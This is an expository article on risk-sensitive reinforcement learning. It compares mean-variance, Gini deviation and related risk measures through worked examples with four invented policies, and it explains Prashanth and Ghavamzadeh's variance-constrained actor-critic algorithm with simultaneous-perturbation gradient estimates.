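# Risk-sensitive actor-critic methods and the choice of a risk measure for learning agents

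## Returns, policies and what an average leaves out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. The standard aim is to find the way of acting that earns the most reward on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces or supplements the average with a criterion that also depends on how much the total reward varies between runs, or on how bad the bad runs are. Actor-critic methods are a main way to pursue either aim from experience. They train one component to act and a second to estimate how well the first is doing.

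Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014) point out in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* that operations research and finance studied risk in multi-step decisions long before machine learning did. Their application was traffic lights, where they wanted drivers' delays to vary less. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a medical example. An aggressive treatment may work best for most patients but badly hurt a few, so a doctor may prefer a milder one that works slightly less well for the majority.

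### States, rewards and returns

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process, whose theory goes back to Richard Bellman in the 1950s. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this Markov property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

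One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

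A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. It assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. In the methods below, these probabilities depend on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network.

The return is the total reward of one run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The return is random because the same policy, started in the same state, can lead to different rewards by chance.

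The value function v(s) is the expected return of a run that starts in state s and follows the policy from there. The action value q(s, a) is the same thing for a run that starts with action a. Values in different states hang together, because a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[ R + γ v(S′) ]

where R is the next reward, S′ is the next state, and the expectation runs over both the policy's choice of action and the environment's response. Sutton and Barto illustrate it on a small grid where an agent steps north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. The centre square has no reward of its own, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and nine tenths of that is 0.675, which matches the 0.7 that the book lists for the centre.

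The Bellman equation works because an agent can calculate its overall average return by taking the average return from each possible next state and weighting it by the probability of reaching that state. Most other summaries of a distribution, including the median, can't be combined this way, which causes much of the difficulty in risk-sensitive learning.

For the best policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions instead of averaging over them with the policy's probabilities. An agent that knew all the transition probabilities could in principle solve it. In practice, the probabilities may be unknown or there may be too many states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that a fast computer would take thousands of years to solve the equation exactly. This is why researchers study methods that learn approximate solutions from experience.

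### The critic, the actor and one update

Temporal-difference learning estimates values without waiting for a run to finish. After a single step the agent holds a reward R and its own current estimate for the next state, v(S′). Together they give a slightly better-informed guess about the state that it has just left. The gap between the new guess and the old one is the temporal-difference error:

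δ = R + γ v(S′) − v(S)

The agent then adds a small fraction of δ to v(S). Sutton and Barto compare this to a commuter who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later, on reaching the car, the commuter sees rain and expects to need another 35 minutes. A temporal-difference learner immediately raises the estimate for leaving the office towards 40. A Monte Carlo method, which relies on complete returns, must wait until the commuter gets home, 43 minutes after leaving, to correct the estimate towards 43.

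That takes care of prediction. To improve the policy itself, an agent can adjust θ in whatever direction raises the expected return, an approach called policy gradient. There is an obvious obstacle. Changing θ changes the actions, and the actions change which states the agent visits, in a way that depends on an environment it may not know. The policy gradient theorem removes the obstacle. The gradient of the expected return is proportional to

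E[ q(S, A) ∇ log π(A|S) ]

with states and actions drawn from runs of the current policy, and no derivative of the state frequencies appears in it. The term ∇ log π(A|S) is the direction in which θ must move to make the action just taken more likely. Multiplying it by the action's value means that the agent takes larger steps towards actions that lead to larger returns.

The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, uses the observed return G in place of q. Its steps are correct on average but noisy, since one lucky run can change θ a lot. Subtracting a baseline b(S) from G reduces the noise without changing the average step. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1 for any θ, so their gradients sum to zero, and a baseline that does not depend on the action cancels out on average. An estimate of v(S) is a natural baseline.

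An actor-critic method goes one step further and uses the temporal-difference error in place of G − b(S). The actor is the policy, with parameters θ. The critic is the value estimate, with parameters w. After every step of experience, both learn from the same δ:

1. Critic: w ← w + η δ ∇v(S)
2. Actor: θ ← θ + ζ δ ∇ log π(A|S)

The step sizes η and ζ are small positive numbers. (In discounted tasks, Sutton and Barto also shrink the actor's step by a further factor of γ at each successive time step of a run.)

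For example, suppose the critic values the current state at 10. The agent picks one of two equally likely actions, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state the critic values at 12. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 10.8 − 10 = 1.8, so the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. If the critic stores one number per state and η is 0.1, its estimate for the old state rises to 10.18. If the actor stores one preference per action, converts preferences to probabilities with a softmax and also uses a step size of 0.1, the probability of the chosen action rises from 50% to about 54.5%. A negative error would have lowered both the estimate and the probability.

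Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh note that a critic's explicit value estimate lowers the variance of the gradient estimate but adds bias. When the critic misjudges the value of the next state, the error carries into the actor's update. Sutton and Barto think this tradeoff is often worthwhile because lower variance speeds up learning and the agent can update as it goes along.

### Beyond the mean

Everything so far concerns the expected return. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use two lotteries to show what it leaves out. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing; the other pays 50 for sure. Both have a mean of 50, so an agent that maximises the mean is indifferent between them, but most people take the sure 50.

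A risk measure assigns a single number to a random return, so that an agent can rank policies by something other than the mean. Rojas and Lee (2025) observe in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that the choice of function determines what "risk" means. One common criterion is the mean return minus a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Another, CVaR, averages only the worst few per cent of runs. A higher number is better when returns are measured as rewards, but writers in finance often measure losses, for which lower is better.

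A task with many steps also requires choosing where to apply the risk measure. Static risk applies it once, to the return of the whole run. Nested risk applies a one-step measure recursively at every time step, so that each step's value includes the risk of later steps. Many papers use "dynamic" to mean nested, including Luo and Delage's *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026). However, Rojas and Lee note that a dynamic risk measure in the formal sense need not have the nested structure.

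### Chance and ignorance

Returns can be uncertain for two reasons. The environment may be random even to an agent that knows it perfectly, as a fair coin toss is, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The agent may also not know the environment, as when it tosses a coin whose bias it has never measured, and this is called epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

In Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's account, risk-sensitive decision processes deal with chance, and robust ones deal with uncertainty about the model's parameters. A robust method typically takes a set of possible environments and looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of them. Rigter's scheme is more useful because it separates the source of uncertainty from the way of handling it. An agent with a probability distribution over possible environments can apply a risk measure to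 chance and uncertainty about the environment together. The robust method, as Rigter describes it, needs no such probabilities, but it can give up a lot of performance in likely environments to guard against a very unlikely one. It is also risk-neutral about chance, since it averages over chance outcomes within each environment.

### Four policies

Four invented policies make the choice of criterion concrete. Each one produces a return with at most two possible outcomes.

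| Policy | Usual return | Rare return | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, always | none | 8 |
| B | 12, with probability 0.9 | 0, with probability 0.1 | 10.8 |
| C | 12, with probability 0.99 | −40, with probability 0.01 | 11.48 |
| D | 9, with probability 0.9 | 40, with probability 0.1 | 12.1 |

The mean ranks them D, C, B, A, and an ordinary actor-critic would arrive at the same order. Suppose a single state has four actions, each of which leads to one of these returns and ends the run, and the actor starts by choosing among them evenly. A critic that has learned the value of this state estimates it at about 10.6, the average of the four means. A good run of C then gives an error of about +1.4 and a bad run about −50.6, so one bad run cancels some 36 good ones. But there are 99 good runs for every bad one, so on balance the updates still favour C over the sure 8. The average does take account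 of the bad run, but a loss of 40 with a probability of one in a hundred takes only 0.4 off C's mean, which stays well above 8.

Rigter grants that the mean is a natural objective when an agent will run a policy many times, because luck evens out. A designer who thinks −40 understates the harm could also keep the mean as the objective and replace −40 with a lower number. That number would have to be below −388 to bring C's mean below A's, and below −108 to bring it below B's. Rigter objects to this kind of change because designing rewards is already hard, and inflated penalties make it hard to tell what the agent is optimising, particularly where the original reward had a clear meaning such as money or time.

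The table gives the probabilities, so the only uncertainty is the chance outcome of each run. An agent that had to learn the probabilities from experience would also be uncertain about them. In 100 runs of C, it has about a 37% chance of never seeing the −40, and it would then mistake C for a policy that always returns 12.

Even when the true probabilities are known, it is not obvious which of the four policies an agent should learn. D has the highest mean and never returns less than 9, so it beats A in every run. But most of its advantage over B and C comes from an unusually high return in one run out of ten, and if C and D were run independently, C would have the higher return about 89% of the time. B and C usually return the same 12. B fails ten times as often as C, but its failures lose only the reward. A is the only policy with a certain return.

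## Variance as a measure of risk

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by weighing the mean of a portfolio's return against its variance, and the approach later spread to other fields. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, mention power systems with renewable sources, inventory management and fairness in queues. A mean-variance agent maximises

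E[G] − λ Var(G)

where λ sets how much mean it will give up for a lower variance. Alternatively, it maximises the mean subject to a limit, Var(G) ≤ c. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh built their actor-critic algorithms around a limit, while Tamar and Mannor (2013), in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, used the penalty.

In 1966 William Sharpe proposed instead dividing the mean return in excess of a riskless benchmark by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The Sharpe ratio needs no λ, and it has no units, so it is the same in dollars and in cents. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, take the benchmark to be the highest mean among policies with zero variance. For the four invented policies, that benchmark is A's certain 8. B then has a ratio of 0.78, C 0.67 and D 0.44, while A has no ratio because its standard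 deviation is zero.

Markowitz's investor makes a single choice, whereas Sobel's *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982) derives a formula for the variance of the discounted return when decisions are made step by step. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee's *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989) instead penalises variability in the stream of rewards. The two approaches can give sharply different answers about which policy is risky.

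### Variance between runs and variance between steps

Let R_t be the reward at step t. Researchers use three quantities:

- The variance of the return is Var(G) = E[G²] − E[G]².
- The long-run variance is the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) E[ Σ (R_t − ρ)² ] over the first T steps, where ρ is the long-run average reward per step.
- The reward volatility is (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (R_t − J)² ], where J = (1 − γ) E[G] is an average reward per step that gives earlier steps more weight.

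*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward volatility, a discounted version of the long-run variance. Both measure how far individual rewards are from an average reward, so they don't capture how the rewards within a run add up.

For example, take three ways of earning a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, with γ = 0.9:

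| Rewards | Variance of return | Reward volatility | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 alternate | 0 | 0.249 | 0.25 |
| A fair coin decides each step | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One coin toss decides every step | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The per-step measures barely distinguish the three, even though alternating rewards give the same return in every run and a single coin toss gives a return of either 0 or 10. In the last row, the long-run variance depends on which average the deviations are measured from. The table uses the average over all runs. The variance would be zero if it used each run's own average, since the reward never changes within a run. Baykal-Gürsoy and Ross (1992), in *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, likewise separate two definitions of long-run variability that generally differ.

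Bisi and colleagues proved that the variance of the return is at most the volatility divided by (1 − γ)². The single coin toss reaches this bound, as 0.25/0.01 = 25. Low volatility therefore guarantees a low variance of the return, but the reverse doesn't hold. In their example, nothing is random and the agent repeats one of two actions. Each action produces gains and losses that cancel out, but one action's swings are ten times as large. The variance of the return is zero for both, while the volatility is 1/γ for the action with smaller swings and 100/γ for the other. If the action with larger swings also earns a tiny bonus, a mean-variance agent always takes it. Bisi and colleagues consider this a drawback of using the variance of the return, because a trading desk has to watch its profit and loss every day.

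Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, draw the opposite conclusion from a maze. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a safe path leads to a goal with a fixed positive reward, so the return on this path is certain. Yet raising the goal's reward from 10 to 20 raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36, which makes the path look riskier. Per-step measures make sense if someone is affected by swings in reward as they happen, but if only the total matters, they can penalise a policy for risk it doesn't have.

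### A Bellman equation for the second moment

The variance of the return has a recursion much like the one for the mean. Let u(s) be the expected squared return, or second moment, of a run that starts in state s. The return is one reward plus the discounted return G′ from the next state, so

G² = (R + γG′)² = R² + 2γRG′ + γ²G′²

By the Markov property, once the next state S′ is known, the rest of the run does not depend on the reward just received. The average of G′ in the middle term is therefore v(S′), and taking expectations gives

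u(s) = E[ R² + 2γR v(S′) + γ² u(S′) ]

The variance is then u(s) − v(s)².

This equation is exact for a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, provided that v is the true value function, the second moment is finite, and the expectation is taken jointly over the reward and the next state. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh print a version that squares the mean reward for each state and action instead of the reward itself, which is exact only when the state and action determine the reward. For policy B, run as a single step, their version would give a second moment of 10.8² = 116.64 instead of 129.6, and therefore a variance of zero. Their critic avoids this error because its updates use the square of the reward the agent received.

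Sobel's original formula works with the variance directly. Writing σ²(s) for the variance of the return from s, and δ for the temporal-difference error calculated with the true values, it amounts to

σ²(s) = E[δ²] + γ² E[ σ²(S′) ]

The first term is the uncertainty that the next step resolves, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In one of Sobel's examples, with γ = 0.5, an agent can either take a safe stream of rewards worth 3 or wait, without any reward, for a prize worth 20 that arrives with probability 0.2 at each step. Waiting has a slightly higher mean of 3.33. Each step of waiting has E[δ²] = 11.1 and leaves the agent waiting with probability 0.8, so σ² = 11.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × σ², which gives σ² = 13.9. At λ = 0.1, waiting scores only 1.94, so the agent takes the safe stream.

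### Why dynamic programming fails

The variance of a given policy is easy to calculate, but finding the best policy is much harder. Dynamic programming works backwards, choosing the best continuation from each later state before choosing the earlier actions. This is valid only if a better continuation can never make the whole plan worse. Sobel showed that variance, unlike the mean, does not satisfy this condition.

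The counterexample again has γ = 0.5. A rich state gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 2, while a poor state gives no reward. From the poor state, an agent can move to the rich one for a return of 1 or stay forever for a return of 0, both with zero variance. Now add an earlier step, also in the poor state, that takes the agent to the rich state half the time and otherwise leaves it in the poor state. Runs that reach the rich state on this first step return 1. The others return 0.5 if the agent then moves and 0 if it stays, so the overall variance is 1/16 with moving and 1/4 with staying. If moving had a slight variance of its own, minimising variance backward from the last step would lead the agent to stay, which gives a higher overall variance. This happens because the overall variance also depends on how far apart the mean returns of the branches are, which can't be determined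 from the variances within them.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent that has had good luck early in a run may deliberately seek losses later, to bring the total back towards its average. In a variation on one of their examples, a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1, and it can then take or decline a further reward of 1. If it always takes the reward, the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes the reward only after an unlucky toss, the total is always 1. When λ is above 2, the second plan scores higher, so the agent declines the reward after a lucky toss. The plan is not time-consistent, because an agent that recalculated after the toss would choose a sure 1 over a sure 0. It also requires the agent to remember its past rewards, since the current state doesn't reveal how the toss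 came out.

Xia and Yu found a way to bring dynamic programming back. For any number y, the average of (G − y)² is at least Var(G), and the two are equal when y is the mean. The best mean-variance score is therefore the maximum, over both y and the policy, of

E[ G − λ(G − y)² ]

For a fixed y, this is the average of a function of the total reward, so dynamic programming can maximise it if the state includes the reward so far. Their algorithm sets y to the mean of the current policy, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats. The score never falls, but the search can stop at a local optimum. In their experiments, it found the global optimum in portfolio selection and queueing, but only local optima in inventory management.

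### Which problems are hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also considered a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps and known probabilities and rewards. They showed that a fast method is unlikely to exist for deciding, in every case, whether any policy has a total reward with a mean of at least b and a variance of at most c.

If policies can use the reward so far or the whole history, this problem is NP-hard, whether or not they can randomise, so no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the decision process it constructs, a coin toss either ends the run with a total of 0 or sends the agent through the list, where it must add or subtract each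 number. The variance is zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel out, which means the added numbers and the subtracted numbers have equal sums. With 3, 5 and 8, for instance, the agent can add 3 and 5 and subtract 8.

Replacing the limit with a penalty doesn't make this process easier to solve. If the agent reaches a total of x after surviving the coin toss, its score is x/2 − λx²/4, which is highest at x = 1/λ. The agent then has to find the additions and subtractions that come closest to 1/λ, which is a puzzle of the same kind.

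If policies can use only the time and the current state, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. The problem is easier if policies can also track past rewards. When rewards are whole numbers no larger than K, and these policies can randomise, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that decides, in time polynomial in K and the size of the problem, whether a policy exists with a mean of exactly b and a variance of at most c. They also show how to approximate the whole trade-off between mean and variance. They left open whether an exact algorithm of this kind exists when the mean may be anything above b.

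These results concern the variance of the total reward. The long-run variance of the per-step reward is easier to handle because it depends only on how often each reward occurs, not on which rewards occur in the same run. Sobel showed in *Mean-variance tradeoffs in an undiscounted MDP* (1994) that a linear program can compute the best trade-offs if every policy settles into a single long-run pattern. Kawai and Katoh showed in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process* (1987) that the best policy under a limit on this variance mixes at most two deterministic policies. Ma and colleagues reach the global optimum for a Sharpe ratio based on per-step variance, with a method that uses the ratio found in each round to set the weight on risk in the next. However, per-step variance can miss nearly all the risk in the total reward, as the coin tosses above show, so being easier to handle is not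 enough reason to choose it.

### Better in every run, but ranked last

A more basic objection to variance applies even when there is only one decision to make. With λ = 0.1, the four policies score as follows:

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B: 12, rarely 0 | 10.8 | 12.96 | 9.50 |
| C: 12, very rarely −40 | 11.48 | 26.77 | 8.80 |
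| D: 9, sometimes 40 | 12.1 | 86.49 | 3.45 |

D ranks last, well below A, even though it beats A by at least 1 in every run. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013), in *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, point out that a limit on variance can likewise lead an agent to forgo a guaranteed profit merely because its size varies. Writers on risk measures call the missing property monotonicity, and many treat it as an axiom.

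Variance counts unusually high returns as risk. The returns of 40 account for 90% of D's variance. Changing λ doesn't help much. D falls below A once λ exceeds about 0.047, but B overtakes C only once λ exceeds about 0.049. Any λ large enough to rank B, which has mild failures, above C, which has a rare disaster, therefore also ranks D below A. A limit can do even worse. Setting c = 50 rules out D and leaves C with the highest mean of the remaining three, so the agent would pick C, the only policy that can lose 40.

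The ranking also depends on the units. Luo and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the mean by that constant but the variance by its square. Dividing all four policies' returns by ten while keeping λ = 0.1 changes the order from B, C, A, D to D, C, B, A. A designer who rescales rewards to stabilize training must also rescale λ, or the agent's risk aversion will change.

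### Semivariance and Gini deviation

One reply is to count only the bad half of the variation. Semivariance averages the squared distance from the mean over returns below it and counts returns above it as zero. The Sortino ratio does the same for the Sharpe ratio, dividing by a downside standard deviation. Another reply, which Luo and colleagues favour, is Gini deviation. It is half the average distance between the returns of two independent runs:

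½ E|G₁ − G₂|

Gini deviation scales with the rewards as the mean does, because it involves no squaring. The table uses a weight of 0.1 for semivariance and 1 for Gini deviation because the two have different units.

| Policy | Mean − 0.1 × semivariance | Mean − Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9.63 | 9.72 |
| C | 8.83 | 10.97 |
| D | 11.24 | 9.31 |

D now ranks above A under both criteria, but semivariance does not guarantee this. D's usual return of 9 is below its own mean of 12.1, so it counts as a shortfall even though it is higher than any return from A. Once the weight exceeds about 0.47, D falls below A again. Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target, such as 8, requires somebody to choose the target, but it removes this problem because raising a return can never increase its shortfall from a fixed number. It also makes the criterion an average of a function of the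 total reward, which dynamic programming can handle once the state includes the reward so far.

Gini deviation guarantees that D beats A, as long as its weight λ is at most 1. Luo and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of the quantiles of the return. Subtracting λ times the Gini deviation from the mean gives the p-quantile a weight of 1 − λ(2p − 1), which is never negative when λ is at most 1, so a policy that is better in every outcome can't score lower. At λ = 1, the score is the average return of the worse of two independent runs. Two runs of C will usually both avoid the −40, which is why C comes first in the table. This is a serious weakness for a designer whose main worry is the −40, and on these four policies plain variance penalizes C more heavily.

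The practical case for Gini deviation is that agents can learn with it more easily than with variance. Luo and colleagues derived a policy gradient for it and tested the method on a maze, a lunar-landing game and simulated robots, all modified so that some routes were clearly riskier. The method found policies with high returns and low variance in cases where variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy.

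### When steadiness is the goal

Another reply is that the ranking is not a mistake. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a manufacturer who wants to deposit as much material as possible on a surface, but also wants the finished components to be alike. If the return is the amount deposited, a component with 40 units among others with 9 may be a defect, and a penalty on variance correctly discourages it. Such a penalty also suits the traffic lights that Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh studied, if drivers value a predictable journey as well as a short one.

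In these cases, a higher return isn't always better, so D is not better than A in every outcome. The return measures a physical quantity, and its value to the people concerned depends partly on how much it varies. The objection still fully applies when the return already measures everything the designer cares about, as money does for many investors, because an agent that chooses A over D then gives up value for no benefit.

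## An actor-critic algorithm with a limit on variance

Sobel's counterexample rules out minimising variance by working backwards from the last step, and finding the best mean-variance policy is NP-hard. Gradient methods avoid both problems by giving up any guarantee of finding the best policy. They start from some policy and repeatedly make small changes that improve the criterion. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) gives much the same reason for using gradients with most other risk measures.

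In 2013, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, proposed an actor-critic method of this kind, and a longer journal version followed in 2016. Every run starts in the same state s₀. Let V(θ) be the mean return from s₀ under the policy with parameters θ, and let U(θ) be the mean squared return. The problem is to

maximise V(θ) subject to U(θ) − V(θ)² ≤ c

### A price for variance

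A gradient method can climb a function, but it can't directly respect a limit. Lagrangian relaxation turns the limit into a penalty and lets the algorithm learn the penalty's weight, λ, along with the policy:

L(θ, λ) = V(θ) − λ [ U(θ) − V(θ)² − c ]

For a fixed λ, the term λc is constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises the mean minus λ times the variance. What changes is how λ gets its value. The actor adjusts θ to raise L, while a separate update adjusts λ to lower it. This second update raises λ whenever the variance exceeds c and lowers it, though never below zero, whenever the variance is under c. The multiplier therefore works like a price that goes up for as long as the agent takes too much of something. (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh print L with the opposite sign and swap "raise" and "lower".)

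Suppose the agent must pick one of the four invented policies and c = 20. At λ = 0, L is highest for D, whose variance of 86.5 is far above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.010, C has the highest L, but its variance of 26.8 is still too high. Once λ passes 0.049, B has the highest L, and its variance of 13.0 meets the limit. The designer had to choose only c, not λ. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh think that people usually find it more natural to name an upper bound on the variance than the right trade-off between variance and mean.

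### Why the gradient is hard to estimate

The actor needs the gradient of L with respect to θ, which is

∇L = (1 + 2λV) ∇V − λ ∇U

The policy gradient theorem takes care of ∇V. Written as an average over runs, with n counting steps from zero, it says

∇V = E[ Σ γⁿ q(Sₙ, Aₙ) ∇log π(Aₙ|Sₙ) ]

For ∇U, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh differentiate the Bellman equation for the second moment, u(s) = E[R² + 2γR v(S′) + γ² u(S′)]. The last term passes the derivative on to the next state with a factor of γ², and the middle term contributes a derivative of v(S′). Following the derivative through all later states gives

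∇U = E[ Σ γ²ⁿ ( u(Sₙ, Aₙ) ∇log π(Aₙ|Sₙ) + 2γ Rₙ₊₁ ∇v(Sₙ₊₁) ) ]

where u(s, a) is the second moment of a run that starts with action a.

This formula creates two difficulties. The first is that the two gradients weight the states differently, because one discounts later steps by γⁿ and the other by γ²ⁿ. At γ = 0.9, a state reached after ten steps has a weight of 0.35 in ∇V but only 0.12 in ∇U. An agent can handle this by applying both weights to the same run. The greater difficulty is that the term ∇v(Sₙ₊₁) requires the gradient of the mean return from every state the agent might visit, whereas an ordinary actor-critic requires it only from the start state. A critic estimates values, and it would be impractical for it to also estimate a vector of derivatives in each state.

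### Nudging every parameter at once

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh avoid the formula altogether. They run a second policy with slightly different parameters and compare the two results. The obvious way to do this is to nudge one parameter at a time, in both directions, but a policy with 1,000 parameters would then need 2,000 evaluations for a single gradient. Simultaneous perturbation, which J. C. Spall introduced in 1992, needs only two. It tosses a fair coin for each parameter to get Δᵢ = +1 or −1, evaluates the policy at θ and at θ + εΔ, and estimates every slope from the same difference:

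∂V/∂θᵢ ≈ [ V(θ + εΔ) − V(θ) ] / (εΔᵢ)

It may seem odd that one number can reveal many slopes. Take two parameters whose true slopes are 3 and 1. The four possible nudges are equally likely:

| Nudge Δ | Change in V, divided by ε | Estimated slopes |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| (+1, −1) | 2 | 2 and −2 |
| (−1, +1) | −2 | 2 and −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | 4 and 4 |

No single estimate is right, and half of them have the wrong sign for the second parameter. But the estimates average 3 and 1, because the other parameter's effect is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate. If V is curved, the estimates also have a bias proportional to ε, so a smaller nudge reduces it.

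The same comparison gives the slopes of U. It removes both obstacles, because the agent needs only the mean and the second moment from the start state, for two policies. However, the estimated slopes are noisy. The variance of each estimate is the sum of the squares of all the other slopes, so with 1,000 parameters with slopes of similar size, the typical error in one estimate is about 32 times the slope itself. An agent can average this noise away over many small steps, but a large policy may still take longer to learn than a small one, even though each estimate needs only two evaluations regardless of the number of parameters.

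Spall's original estimator, which compares θ + εΔ with θ − εΔ, is more accurate. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh use θ itself as one of the two policies because the multiplier's update needs the variance of the current policy, so Spall's comparison would require a third run. They also give a version that draws the nudges from a normal distribution, and versions that estimate the curvature of L and take Newton steps.

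### One round of updates

Each round begins with two simulated runs, one with parameters θ and the other with θ + εΔ. The critic estimates v(s) and u(s) as weighted sums of features of the state, with weights w and z. After each step, it calculates the usual temporal-difference error δ for the value and another for the second moment:

δ₂ = R² + 2γR v(S′) + γ² u(S′) − u(S)

With φ(S) standing for the features of the current state, the updates are then:

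1. Critic: w ← w + η δ φ(S) and z ← z + η δ₂ φ(S), with separate weights for the second run
2. Actor: θᵢ ← θᵢ + (ζ / εΔᵢ) [ (1 + 2λV)(V⁺ − V) − λ(U⁺ − U) ]
3. Multiplier: λ ← λ + κ (U − V² − c)

Here V and U are the critic's estimates at s₀ for the current policy, V⁺ and U⁺ are the same estimates for the nudged policy, and η, ζ and κ are step sizes. The algorithm also keeps each parameter within a fixed interval and λ between zero and a cap.

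For example, take a policy with two parameters, and suppose that the critic estimates V = 10 and U = 124, for a variance of 24. Let c = 20, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The coin tosses give Δ = (+1, −1), and the second run gives V⁺ = 9.9 and U⁺ = 120, for a variance of about 22. The nudge has cost 0.1 of mean return and removed 2 units of variance. The actor's bracket is

(1 + 2 × 0.1 × 10)(−0.1) − 0.1 × (−4) = −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1

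The bracket is positive, so the actor moves in the direction of the nudge. With ζ = 0.01, the first parameter rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01. The variance exceeds the limit by 4, so with κ = 0.001 the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.104. At λ = 0 the bracket would have been −0.1, so the actor would have moved the opposite way. The two effects cancel at λ = 0.05.

The example also shows that the method needs a very accurate critic. An error of 1% in U⁺, or about 1.2, changes the bracket by 0.12, which is enough to reverse the update. A larger ε would make the real difference between the two policies easier to detect, but it would also increase the bias from curvature.

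The same method can maximise the Sharpe ratio. This objective has no λ, so the agent doesn't have to evaluate the current policy and can use the nudged run alone. However, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh observe that simultaneous perturbation with two runs is more efficient and works better in general.

### Three speeds of learning

The actor's update makes sense only if the critic's estimates fit the current policy, and the multiplier's update makes sense only if the policy has adapted to the current λ. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh let the actor and the multiplier learn side by side at different speeds, instead of running nested loops and waiting for each inner loop to finish. All the step sizes shrink over time, but κ shrinks faster than ζ, so λ eventually becomes nearly constant on the actor's timescale. The critic learns fastest, and in the journal version it also runs for longer and longer before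 each actor update so that its estimates can settle. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (2026) describes two speeds, with the critic faster than the actor, as a common design for actor-critic methods, and the limit on variance adds a third speed for the multiplier.

The convergence proof follows the same order. For a fixed policy, the critic's weights converge. For a fixed λ, if ε is small enough, the policy parameters end up close to a point where the gradient of L is zero. Finally, λ converges, and the pair (θ, λ) reaches a local saddle point, where no small change in θ raises L and no small change in λ lowers it. The resulting policy meets the limit on variance.

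That guarantee is weaker than it may sound:

- It is local. A quite different policy may have a higher mean and still meet the limit.
- It concerns the critic's estimates. If the features can't represent the second moment well, the estimated variance may be below c while the true variance is above it.
- The limit is sure to hold only if λ settles below its cap. If λ ends at the cap, the policy may still be too variable.
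- The proof describes what happens after unlimited learning. Nothing keeps the variance below c along the way, which matters if the agent learns in the real world rather than in a simulator.
- The parameters can come to rest at an unstable point, such as a minimum or a ridge of L. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh suggest adding some randomness to the policy to dislodge them, but they have no proof that this works.

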